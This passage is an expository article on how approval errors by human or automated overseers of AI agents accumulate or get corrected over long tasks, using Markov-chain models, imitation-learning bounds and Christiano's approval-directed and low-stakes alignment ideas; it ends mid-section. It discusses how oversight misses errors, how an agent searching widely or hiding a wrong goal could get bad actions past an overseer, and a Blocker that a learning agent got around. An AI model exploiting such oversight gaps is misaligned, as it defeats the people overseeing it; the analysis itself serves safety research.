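# How Approval Errors Accumulate or Get Corrected Over Long AI Agent Tasks

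## What an approval error is and a simple model of its course

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads the state of a task, proposes an action such as a shell command or a change to a file, receives the result and proposes the next action. A long task takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds. Companies that do not want an agent to act alone often have a person or a second program approve or refuse each action before it takes effect. Some of those approvals are wrong, for example because the approver is tired or misses a flaw in a long command. The agent then does something it should not have done and continues the task from there.

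A single approval error usually does little harm, because most of what an agent does on a computer is easy to undo for a while. Over a long task, errors may build up faster than anyone corrects them until the task fails, or later checks and saved copies may allow them to be corrected in time. The outcome depends on how often errors occur, how quickly someone finds them and how soon they become permanent. A model with one number for each of these is enough to show how they interact.

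### A wrong mapping at step 12

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer table from an old database to a new one. The old table holds two e-mail addresses for each customer, one for the person who uses the product and one for the person who pays for it. An employee reads every command before it runs. At step 10 she saves a copy of the whole database. At step 12 the agent proposes a script that maps the old columns to the new ones but swaps the two e-mail addresses. The column names look alike, the other forty lines are correct, and she approves the script. Over the next twenty steps the agent copies the rows, rebuilds the indexes and points the billing system at the new table. Each of those commands would be correct if the table contained what she and the agent think it does. At step 35 the billing system e-mails the month's invoices, and several thousand go to the wrong people.

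The staff member is the *overseer*, the person or program that approves or refuses an agent's proposals. Each command is a *step*, a single action that the overseer can approve or refuse, and the *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps and results in one run. She made an *approval error* at step 12 because she approved a step that she would have refused if she had fully understood it. The definition depends on her own standards, so if she had seen the swap and wanted it, approving it would not have been an approval error, however bad the idea. The opposite mistake is a *false refusal*, where she refuses a step that she would have approved if she had fully understood it. A false refusal delays the task but doesn't change the database.

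Her error is also *non-adversarial*, meaning that nobody, including the agent, chose the mapping to get it past her. The arithmetic below depends on this. If an agent looked for steps its overseer would miss, her average miss rate could be a poor guide to whether she would miss the next error.

From step 12 to step 34 the task is in a *contaminated state*, meaning it contains an uncorrected error that can still be repaired. If she had compared ten customers with the old table at step 20, the *detection delay*, the number of steps between an error and its discovery, would have been eight. She could then have returned to the copy saved at step 10, losing ten steps of work. The saved copy is a *checkpoint*, and returning to it is a *rollback*. At step 40 the same rollback would still restore the table, but it would not undo the invoices, which are an *external effect*, a change outside the state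 that a rollback restores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an operator can reset a test database but cannot unsend a message.

Their paper also borrows an older distinction from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. In the migration, the script is the fault, the swapped addresses in the table are the error, and the misdirected invoices are the failure. Later review has to catch the error before it leads to the failure. Checking the individual steps in between helps little, because an overseer who keeps reading commands one at a time from step 13 onwards will find nothing to refuse.

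### The agent's error and the overseer's

For the bad mapping to reach the database, the agent had to propose it and the overseer had to let it through. Write e for the chance that a proposed step is bad, and m for the chance that the overseer misses a bad step. The *entry rate* q, the chance per step that an error gets past the overseer and into the task, is then

q = e × m

If an agent proposes a bad step 5% of the time and its overseer misses one bad step in five, the entry rate is 1%. Wang and colleagues study programs that check an agent's output, and they split false acceptances in the same way, into the probability that the output is wrong and the probability that the checker accepts wrong output. They want the second probability measured separately because it can be high even when overall accuracy is good. For example, an overseer who approved everything the first agent proposed would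 be right 95% of the time, but her miss rate, m, would be 100%.

The formula doesn't assume that the agent and the overseer err independently, as long as m is the overseer's miss rate on the agent's own bad steps. Using a general miss rate instead can give a very inaccurate answer. Suppose nine steps in ten are easy and one is hard. On easy steps, the agent errs 1% of the time and the overseer misses 10% of the errors. On hard steps, the agent errs 20% of the time and the overseer misses 60% of the errors. Averaged over all steps, the agent's error rate is 2.9% and the overseer's miss rate is 15%, which gives a product of about 0.4%. The true entry rate is 1.3%, about three times as high, because most of the agent's errors occur on the hard steps, where the overseer misses more of them. For the same reason, a test with planted, obvious mistakes would make overseers look better than they are.

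### The baseline without repair

The crudest model of a long run has no repair in it at all. Every step carries the same chance q of an error, and one error ruins the task. The chance of getting through N steps is then

(1 − q)^N

At q = 1%, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps. At 1,000 steps it is about 4 in 100,000, and keeping it at one half would require an entry rate of about 0.07%. Much of the pessimism about long tasks rests on this formula. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives it for an agent with a fixed failure probability per step, under the stated assumption that steps are independent and alike. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long agent tasks, call it "a useful null model" and say that no one has confirmed it as a law.

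The model's most obvious fault is that it assumes a run can't recover from a mistake. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on a set of command-line tasks, 610 of them successful. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had made at least one error and recovered from it. Nobody was approving the agents' steps, so the figure bears more on e than on q. It still shows that runs can succeed despite errors, so a model of long runs has to allow for recovery.

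### Three states

An appendix by Wang and colleagues contains the smallest model that does so. At any moment, a run is clean, contaminated, or permanently failed. Besides the entry rate, the model has two other rates. The *recovery rate* r is the chance per step that a person or program finds and removes an existing error. The *irreversibility rate* b is the chance per step that an existing error turns into permanent failure. The next table gives the chance of each move in a single step.

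| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This model is a Markov chain, which means that the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. The bottom row makes failure permanent. To find the chance that a run is in each state after N steps, one treats the table as a matrix, raises it to the Nth power and reads the top row, since the run begins clean. The chance of survival is the chance of being in either of the first two states.

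Wang and colleagues set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05 and vary r. They chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. When no errors are repaired (r = 0), a run survives 100 steps with a probability of about 0.11. With r = 0.25, the probability is about 0.64. The agent is no better in the second case and the overseer approves just as many bad steps, so the gain comes entirely from repairing errors after they are approved.

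Survival is a weak standard, though. The model counts a migration as surviving if it ends with the addresses still swapped but no invoice sent, and the company would hardly consider that migration finished. A stricter measure, the chance of ending step 100 in the clean state, rises from about 0.05 to about 0.58 over the same change in r.

### A race between repair and permanent failure

For tasks much longer than 100 steps, the useful quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. In the chain, this rate starts at zero because a clean run cannot fail in one step. At the second step, it is q × b, or 0.0015 with the values above. With r = 0.25, it then climbs for about ten steps and settles near 0.0046.

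A short argument gives the settled value. Take a large number of runs that have not yet failed, and let x be the share of them that are contaminated. Once things have settled, x stays put, so as many runs must enter the contaminated state as leave it. Clean runs enter at the rate q(1 − x). Contaminated runs leave at the rate (r + b)x, some through repair and some through failure. Setting the two equal gives x = q/(q + r + b). Only contaminated runs can fail, and each does so with chance b, so

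long-run hazard ≈ qb/(q + r + b)

For r = 0.25 this comes to 0.0045, against an exact 0.0046. The small gap arises because the approximation leaves out the slow shrinking of the pool of surviving runs. The approximation is good only when r is much larger than q and b. With r = 0 it gives 0.019, while the exact long-run hazard is 0.03. The reciprocal of the expression, (q + r + b)/(qb), gives the exact average number of steps from a clean start to permanent failure for any r. This average is 53 without repair and 220 with r = 0.25.

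When errors are rare, so that q is small compared with the other two rates, the hazard is roughly q × b/(r + b). At each step, there is a chance r that someone repairs an existing error and a chance b that it becomes permanent, so b/(r + b) is the share of errors that become permanent before anyone repairs them. That share is one in six when r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, and when r = 0 every error eventually becomes permanent.

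Wang and colleagues' conclusion that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on r holds for their illustration, which starts from no repair, but not in general. The first and third rows below are their two cases, and the other rows are further calculations using the same chain.

| Case | q | r | b | Average steps to failure | Survival at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 53 | 0.11 |
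| Slow repair | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 120 | 0.44 |
| Faster repair | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 220 | 0.64 |
| Faster repair, r doubled | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 387 | 0.77 |
| Faster repair, q halved | 0.015 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 420 | 0.79 |
| Faster repair, b halved | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 407 | 0.79 |

A little repair makes survival much more likely than no repair. After that, doubling r helps slightly less than halving either of the other two rates. Over 1,000 steps, the faster-repair case survives with a probability of about 0.01, and raising r to 0.95, the highest value possible when b = 0.05, increases this to only about 0.23. To get better than even odds over 1,000 steps, a company would have to let fewer errors in or make fewer of them permanent, however much it spent on finding them. As long as b is above zero, the chance of survival falls to zero as the run gets longer, and repair only changes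 how fast it falls.

### A review every k steps

In the chain, repair can happen at any step, but real review tends to happen at intervals, at the end of a batch or a working day. Wang and colleagues do not work out that case, so what follows is simple arithmetic on their irreversibility rate.

Suppose that nobody looks for errors between reviews, and that every k steps a perfect review finds any error still open to repair and removes it. An error that enters j steps before the review is still repairable when the review comes with probability (1 − b)^j. Errors are equally likely to enter at any point in the interval, so j takes each value from 0 to k − 1 equally often. The average of those probabilities, which is the share of errors that the review comes in time for, is

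(1 − (1 − b)^k)/(kb)

At b = 0.05, the share is about 0.80 with a review every 10 steps and about 0.37 with one every 50. An unrepaired error lasts 1/b steps on average before it becomes permanent, which is 20 steps here. A review interval well below 1/b catches most errors while they can still be repaired, but with an interval well above it, most of the errors the reviewer finds are already permanent.

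With q again at 0.03, a run has about a 0.57 chance of surviving 100 steps if it gets a perfect review every 10 steps. Two perfect reviews, at steps 50 and 100, give about 0.18, not much above the 0.11 with no review. When errors spoil at this rate, checking early helps more than checking thoroughly, so a continuous check that finds an existing error only one time in four at each step does better than either review schedule, at 0.64.

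Real reviewers also miss errors. If a review every 10 steps catches half of the errors present, regardless of what earlier reviews missed, about 57% of errors are corrected in time. If a reviewer who misses an error once will always miss it, the figure drops to 40%, since later reviews add nothing. Mistakes that tend to occur together in this way are called *correlated errors*, and because of them Wang and colleagues would judge a second check by its miss rate on the errors the first check missed.

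### What the model assumes

The chain has constant rates, which is a strong assumption, particularly for the irreversibility rate b. In the migration, b was zero for more than twenty steps and then one at step 35. An overseer who knew that the invoices were due would review once, at step 34, instead of every ten steps, and would catch everything that a rollback could still fix. The periodic formula assumes that the overseer doesn't know which steps are dangerous, so it underestimates how effective she can be when she does.

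Data from Zhao and colleagues can be used to check whether b is constant. For 1,184 failed runs, they marked the step of the decisive error and the step after which they saw no recovery. The median gap between the two was one step. If the rates were constant, the share of runs with a gap of at least a given length would shrink by the same factor with each added step. The gap was at least one step long in 60.9% of the runs, so the factor would be 0.609, and only about 5 runs should have had a gap of more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues counted 239. Their runs seem to mix errors that become irreparable almost at once with errors that stay repairable for a long time. A single average b overstates how much review can help with the first kind and understates it for the second.

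A related gap in the chain is that its top row has no direct route from clean to failed, so every error in the model is repairable for at least one step. A command that deletes the only copy of a file does permanent damage at once, and only the approval decision can prevent it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, audited 2,518 agent runs for unsafe actions, found 65, and judged 75% of them irreversible. Those are the worst actions in the sample and don't represent ordinary errors, but they show that the missing route exists. If one error in ten is immediately permanent and q is 0.03, the hazard can never fall below 0.003 per step. Even if every other error were repaired instantly, survival at 100 steps would be at most about 0.74.

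The chain also assumes independence. A run with one error and a run with six are in the same contaminated state and have the same prospects, and a clean run is as likely to go wrong late as early. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents took a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct one and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents that operate a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These rates are for the agents' own steps, before any oversight. Still, a contaminated run that keeps gathering errors is harder to correct, so r should fall with time spent in that state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the course of a real trajectory may depend on its whole history, and data on actual runs are needed to show whether measured hazards stay nearly constant.

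The last assumption is that errors divide sharply into repairable and permanent ones. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they observed no recovery from it, but they do not claim that recovery was impossible. A better agent, or a person with more time, might have recovered from some of these errors. Spending money can also make some errors repairable. After step 35, the company can write to everyone who received a stranger's invoice, ask them to delete it, and bill the right people a week late. Most of the money will come in, though a few customers may leave. Anyone estimating b has to decide whether that counts as a repair.

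## Learning from an expert who corrects each step

The three-state chain counts an error as repaired or permanent but assigns it no penalty in between. Theorems about *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, assign a penalty to each wrong step and show how the penalties add up over a long run. The learner corresponds to the agent and the expert to the overseer, except that the expert names the right action in a state, whereas an agent's overseer usually only approves or refuses a proposed action.

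### Copying recorded runs

The simplest training method is *behaviour cloning*. An expert performs the task many times, and a program fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the state of the task. Suppose the rule's action differs from the expert's in a fraction ε of the states in the expert's own runs, each run has T steps, and each step adds a penalty between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

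The argument splits the run at the learner's first slip. Until then, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is in states like those in the recordings, and its chance of slipping at a given step is at most its error rate there. These chances add up to at most Tε over the whole run. After the slip, the learner may reach states that no recording contains, where its training doesn't limit how often it errs. It can lose 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in all, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε × T.

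With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 steps, the most a run can lose, so it guarantees nothing. A learner can lose that much. Suppose that on the expert's runs it is always wrong at step 1 and always right at the other 99. Its error rate on those runs is 1%, but if the first mistake makes every later step fail, it loses all 100 steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and still impossible to recover from, the average loss is about 37 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average loss would be 1.

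### Labels for the states the learner reaches

The gap between 1 and 100 comes from states the expert never visited and so never showed how to handle. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed covering these states with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner fits a rule to the expert's actions. In later rounds, the learner performs the task, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner refits the rule to all the labels collected so far.

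Now let ε be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and let u be the largest extra cost one wrong step can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most uTε.

The proof compares 101 imaginary runs of a 100-step task. In run k the learner takes the first k steps and the expert takes the rest, so run 0 is the expert alone and run 100 is the learner alone. Runs 11 and 12, for example, are the same up to step 11. At step 12 the expert chooses in run 11 and the learner chooses in run 12, and the expert finishes both. If they choose the same action, the two runs have the same total penalty. If they choose differently, run 12's penalty is at most u higher. The average difference between the two runs is at most u times the learner's error rate at step 12. Adding up these bounds for all 100 steps gives u × Tε, which is 3 when u =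 3 and ε = 0.01.

The first result measures ε in the expert's states and the second measures it in the learner's own, so the bound falls from 100 to 3 only if the error rate is the same in both. A learner that errs 1% of the time in the expert's states may err far more often in its own, much as Rahman and colleagues' software agents did after a wrong step. DAgger is designed to lower the error rate in the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the fitted rules meets the uTε bound up to an added constant. In that guarantee, ε is the error rate of the best single rule on all the states collected, so DAgger helps little if the learner is too simple to fit the expert's labels.

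In one experiment, a person showed a program how to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floated in space and the kart was put back on it after every fall. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of driving at about 1,000 labelled images a round and five images a second. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the program trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

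### What u measures

The constant u depends on how well the expert can rescue a run after a mistake. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If the mistake is permanent and spoils every later step, u is as large as T, and uTε becomes T²ε again.

The chain's repair rates determine u. Suppose each step in a contaminated or failed state adds 1 to the loss, and an expert who makes no new errors repairs an existing one with probability r = 0.25 per step. If errors never become permanent, a wrong step adds 4 to the loss on average. If they become permanent with probability b = 0.05 per step, a wrong step at the start of a 100-step run adds about 19, because one error in six spoils the rest of the run. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is then at most 4 in the first case and about 19 in the second.

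Recoverability in this sense depends partly on whether the expert notices the error. In the database migration, u is large if the expert who takes over doesn't know the addresses were swapped, even though a rollback could still fix them.

The definition uses the worst case over all wrong steps, so the bound can be very pessimistic. If 99% of a learner's errors each add 3 to the loss and 1% each add 100, then u is 100. The average error adds only about 4, and the proof would also work with this average because it sums the added loss error by error. A task with a few irreversible actions can therefore have a small expected loss if the learner rarely errs on those actions.

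The same analysis applies to an agent whose overseer approves each step. The agent and overseer together are the learner, and the expert is the same overseer with full understanding. If the steps the expert would approve add no loss, the expected loss over T steps is at most uTq, where q is the entry rate. At q = 1% and u = 3, a run of 1,000 steps loses at most 30 steps' worth on average. In the baseline without repair, the same run has a 4 in 100,000 chance of success.

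### When copying alone is enough

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't specify how many recorded runs are needed to reach it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) returned to that question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that lost reward grows quadratically with T in fewer cases than researchers had thought. Their learner trains with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a rule more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. They assume that the expert's own rule is among those the learner can choose from. Their strongest result also requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state and a learner that uses one rule for all steps. Under these conditions, the lost reward grows in proportion to T, or doesn't grow with T at all if the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum.

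For such an expert, the second factor of T disappears if we count errors by the run instead of by the step. A candidate rule that would depart from the expert in a fraction p of runs agrees with all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^n. With a million candidates and about 1,850 recorded runs, we can be 99% sure that every rule that agrees with all of them departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs. Even if each departure ruins an entire run of 100 steps, the average loss per run is at most 1.

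If the learner instead picks a separate rule for each of the 100 steps, from a million candidates at each step, the same guarantee requires about 139,000 recordings, and the loss again grows quadratically. In the worst case, the loss also grows quadratically when the expert acts partly at random, although Foster and colleagues show that a condition much like a small u restores linear growth.

They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate rules, labels on the learner's own states cannot improve on copying alone. They think DAgger's practical benefits are probably real but that current theory is too coarse to explain them. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert. The gain comes from having fewer runs with any error, not from making a run easier to rescue after one.

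The results are worse for machines whose actions are continuous amounts, such as the force a robot arm applies. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) construct problems in which the loss of a broad class of learners grows exponentially with T, even though the expert and the physical system are both stable. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth. For instance, a deviation that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes two remedies: committing to several actions at a time and collecting data from beyond the expert's usual path.

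With discrete actions, error grows at most polynomially. Shell commands and tool calls are discrete, so the exponential result doesn't carry over directly to agents that use them. But a single command can still do unlimited damage, so a bound on average loss offers little protection.

### Mistakes that no expert can repair

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from errors that nobody can undo. At each step, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances,

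μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. If the chance is the same at every step, this is the baseline formula for a run without repair.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. The usual standard in learning theory is only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and an agent that crashes 1,000 times in a million steps does well by that standard. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor. The agent never sees the chances, since surviving a risky action doesn't show how risky it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

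In general, an agent cannot have both. They prove that if the share of steps with a question vanishes, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof constructs a case where each wrong choice is almost harmless but the agent makes a huge number of them. For example, the inputs could be random numbers between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 sections and one of two actions randomly chosen as the safe one in each section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, as their construction allows, the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

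An overseer who makes many small approval errors faces the same arithmetic if none of the damage is reversible.

The positive theorem needs two conditions. The first, *local generalization*, is that when an agent applies the mentor's answer for one input to another, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is fatal. The 10,000 independent sections fail the second condition, because a class that allows every combination of answers gives an agent nothing to generalize from.

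Under these conditions, the agent follows a standard learning algorithm. It also asks the mentor questions, occasionally at random and whenever an input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues show that the number of mistakes times the harm from each shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

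Both shrink at a rate that depends on n, the number of coordinates needed to describe an input. The next table gives these rates for a million steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Coordinates (n) | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

When it takes 100 coordinates to describe the state, the agent asks the expert almost all the time and still has no useful guarantee after a million steps. The state of a software project would take far more than 100 coordinates to describe.

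Local generalization is also hard to achieve in software, where two deletion commands that differ by one character can have very different effects. Plaut and colleagues reply that the condition only has to hold for some way of representing the inputs, and a good representation would place those two commands far apart. The agent must still measure distance in that representation, and if it judges a dangerous command to be familiar, it won't ask the expert.

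*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a successor paper, adds a task for the agent to do. The agent's actions affect which states it reaches later, and it is never reset. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. Some earlier work instead judged an agent only on the states it had got itself into, so an agent in a hopeless state counted as successful if it then acted as well as it could. By the new measure, an agent that ruins its prospects at step 1 loses reward at every later step.

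They prove that the regret per step and how often the agent asks questions both still go to zero. If the total chance of an irreversible departure from the mentor shrinks as the run gets longer, even losing everything after a departure adds little to the average regret per step. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because the rates barely shrink when n is large and it assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar states.

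### A human who blocks dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested per-step approval on agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched the agent for four hours and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe, such as losing a life in a certain part of a game. A program called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions, then took over for the rest of the training. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. A comparison agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them sometimes forgot what it had learned and caused them again.

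In the game *Road Runner* the Blocker did less well. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that rate still gives an even chance of a death within about 7,000 frames. Long after the person had stopped watching, the agent found a way of dying that was missing from the Blocker's training examples. Dying there earned extra points, so training reinforced the actions the Blocker failed to stop, even though the agent was not trying to get past it.

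Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to harder environments because it would require an infeasible amount of human labour. Their human overseer has to see every kind of danger before the Blocker takes over, and rare dangers take a long time to turn up. The help-seeking agents of Plaut and colleagues avoid some of this labour by calling the mentor back whenever a state is unfamiliar. The table above suggests how often they might need to call.

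### When the expert is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on what the expert does when asked. The imitation theorems bound the learner's loss relative to the expert, so a perfect copy of a careless expert has zero loss. The 2024 catastrophe theorem also compares the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues accept this and recommend a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they suggest that it may be better not to build the application.

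The theorem also requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy. An overseer who always misjudges the same kind of command meets this requirement, and the agent will learn her mistake. An overseer who is tired and approves a command at 6 p.m. that she refused at 9 a.m. doesn't meet it unless her tiredness is part of the input.

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful when errors are recoverable. Suppose a share δ of the expert's labels are wrong on the states that the learner reaches, and the learner departs from the labels in a share ε of those states. The learner then takes a wrong action in at most a share ε + δ of them. By the same proof as before, it loses at most uT(ε + δ) more steps than an expert who is always right. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02, u = 3 and T = 100, this bound is 9 steps, compared with 3 if all the expert's labels were correct. If mistakes are permanent,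 so that u is close to 100, the bound is again useless. Measured rates at which people miss bad commands would give an estimate of δ, but u would also have to account for recovery that depends on an expert who makes mistakes.

*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) limits how many mistakes a learner makes when some feedback is false. Suppose the learner makes at most M mistakes when all feedback is true, and at most η pieces of feedback are false. Whenever the feedback reports M + 1 mistakes, some of that feedback must be false, so the learner forgets everything and starts again. It then makes at most (M + 1)(η + 1) − 1 mistakes in total. If M = 10 and an overseer gives false feedback on 1% of 10,000 steps, the limit rises from 10 to 1,110, and it keeps growing with longer runs at the same rate of false feedback. The learner must be able to continue after all of these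 mistakes, so the result is of no use for irreversible ones.

Other methods require less skill from the expert but still rely on the expert for safety. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can reach the best possible performance in the long run even if the mentor is bad at the task, as long as the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one. In robotics, a method called RLIF penalizes the robot when a person intervenes, and according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), it doesn't need the person's corrections to be nearly optimal. The person still has to intervene at the right moments.

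*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also allows a mentor who is far from optimal, in this case one who guides the agent's exploration. If the mentor can be trusted to recognise dangerous actions as they come up, the paper recommends that the mentor only block those actions instead. This is per-step approval, and it depends on the mentor very rarely approving a dangerous step.

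*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) states most exactly how an agent's safety depends on its mentor. Its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain whether pursuing its goal is safe. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not cause an event with a short enough description until a mentor has caused it. Deleting a particular database could be such an event. If a mentor deletes it by mistake, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing the same.

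## Approval-directed agents and Christiano's low-stakes bound

An expert who labels every state has to know the right action in each one. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent whose overseer only has to rate the actions the agent generates.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A *goal-directed agent* instead takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. At chess, an approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would win faster. An action has to look good to both the agent and its overseer, so the agent decides only as well as the weaker of the two, a limit Christiano accepted.

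An agent that perfectly predicted the ratings the overseer would give after considering each action "at length" would avoid every mistake that a few hours of thought would reveal to her. In practice, an agent learns from ratings she has actually given, some after a few seconds, and it may learn to predict those instead. Christiano wrote that, when the stakes are high, he would not want to use a version that learns from examples.

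The rating scale can also lead an agent to take bad risks even when the overseer makes no mistake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for going round, so it crosses. After 100 such bridges, there is a 63% chance that one has collapsed under it. If she rated a collapse at −1,000, the expected rating for crossing would be about −9 and the agent would go round.

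Choosing the highest-rated action also tends to select actions the overseer has overrated. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad but she rates it above every good one. An agent that considers one action has a 0.1% chance of hitting such a mistake, but an agent that compares 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which it will then take. A wider search therefore raises the entry rate q even if nobody is trying to get a bad action past her. When a reader objected that the agent would find a sequence of actions that brainwashed its overseer into approving, Christiano replied that this requires a search over whole sequences. He agreed that a long enough search over single actions would still find some that she misjudges.

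### What happens when the overseer is careless

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If an apathetic overseer only skims proposals, the agent's work will be as careless as her ratings, but the agent won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of what she wants. He expected her to notice the mistake quickly, unless she had deliberately approved actions that concealed it. An agent with a wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem, because she would change the goal if she found out.

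This is a good argument about what kind of error to expect, but a much weaker one about how soon anyone will notice it. In the database migration, a careless overseer gets a script that swaps two columns, and nothing looks wrong until the invoices go out at step 35. In the three-state chain, her carelessness raises q, and the agent's lack of a hidden goal doesn't give her more time to find the error before the invoices go out.

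Concealment can also be unintentional. Suppose that at step 30 the agent proposes deleting the old table and the saved copy to free disk space. An overseer who thinks the migration went well would approve this as routine tidying. In doing so, she would remove both the evidence of the swap and the means of reversing it.

When a mistake's effects appear late, the agent can also repeat it many times before anyone notices. If the agent has learned from her ratings that scripts like this one are fine, it will write similar scripts for other customers. At 50 migrations a day, with invoices going out after 20 working days, 1,000 databases will have the fault before the first complaint arrives. So the damage from a mistaken rating depends on how much harm each decision can do and how many decisions the agent makes before a corrected rating changes its behaviour. Christiano introduced symbols for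 these two quantities seven years later.

### The low-stakes definition

In his essay "Low-stakes alignment" (2021), Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system matters. Sorting support tickets might qualify, but a task where the agent can delete the only copy of a company's accounts doesn't.

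The formal version describes a system that makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the overall outcome if the system chooses y at step t and is *aligned*, meaning it behaves as its overseers intend, at every later step. Then ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two choices at the same step. This is the most expected value that one decision can lose when good decisions follow it, and it is much like the recoverability constant u in the analysis of DAgger. The *latency* k is the number of steps before new data can change behaviour, so the system that chooses at step t + k has trained on everything up to step t.

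Christiano's goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most

O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor". Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the system keeps running. Individual decisions can still do permanent damage, as long as none causes a loss greater than ρ.

U_t is calculated as if all later decisions will be good, so dangerous approvals can look harmless. For example, granting an agent permission to delete databases does not lower U_t if the agent never misuses it, but it increases the damage a later mistake can do. ρ therefore has to cover the worst decision under any permissions the agent might acquire during the run.

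### The online-learning argument

To derive the bound, Christiano first assumes that we can calculate every U_t exactly. As in the DAgger proof, he then adds up the loss from each decision, assuming an aligned system makes all the later ones. The sum equals the whole gap between the real system and the aligned one.

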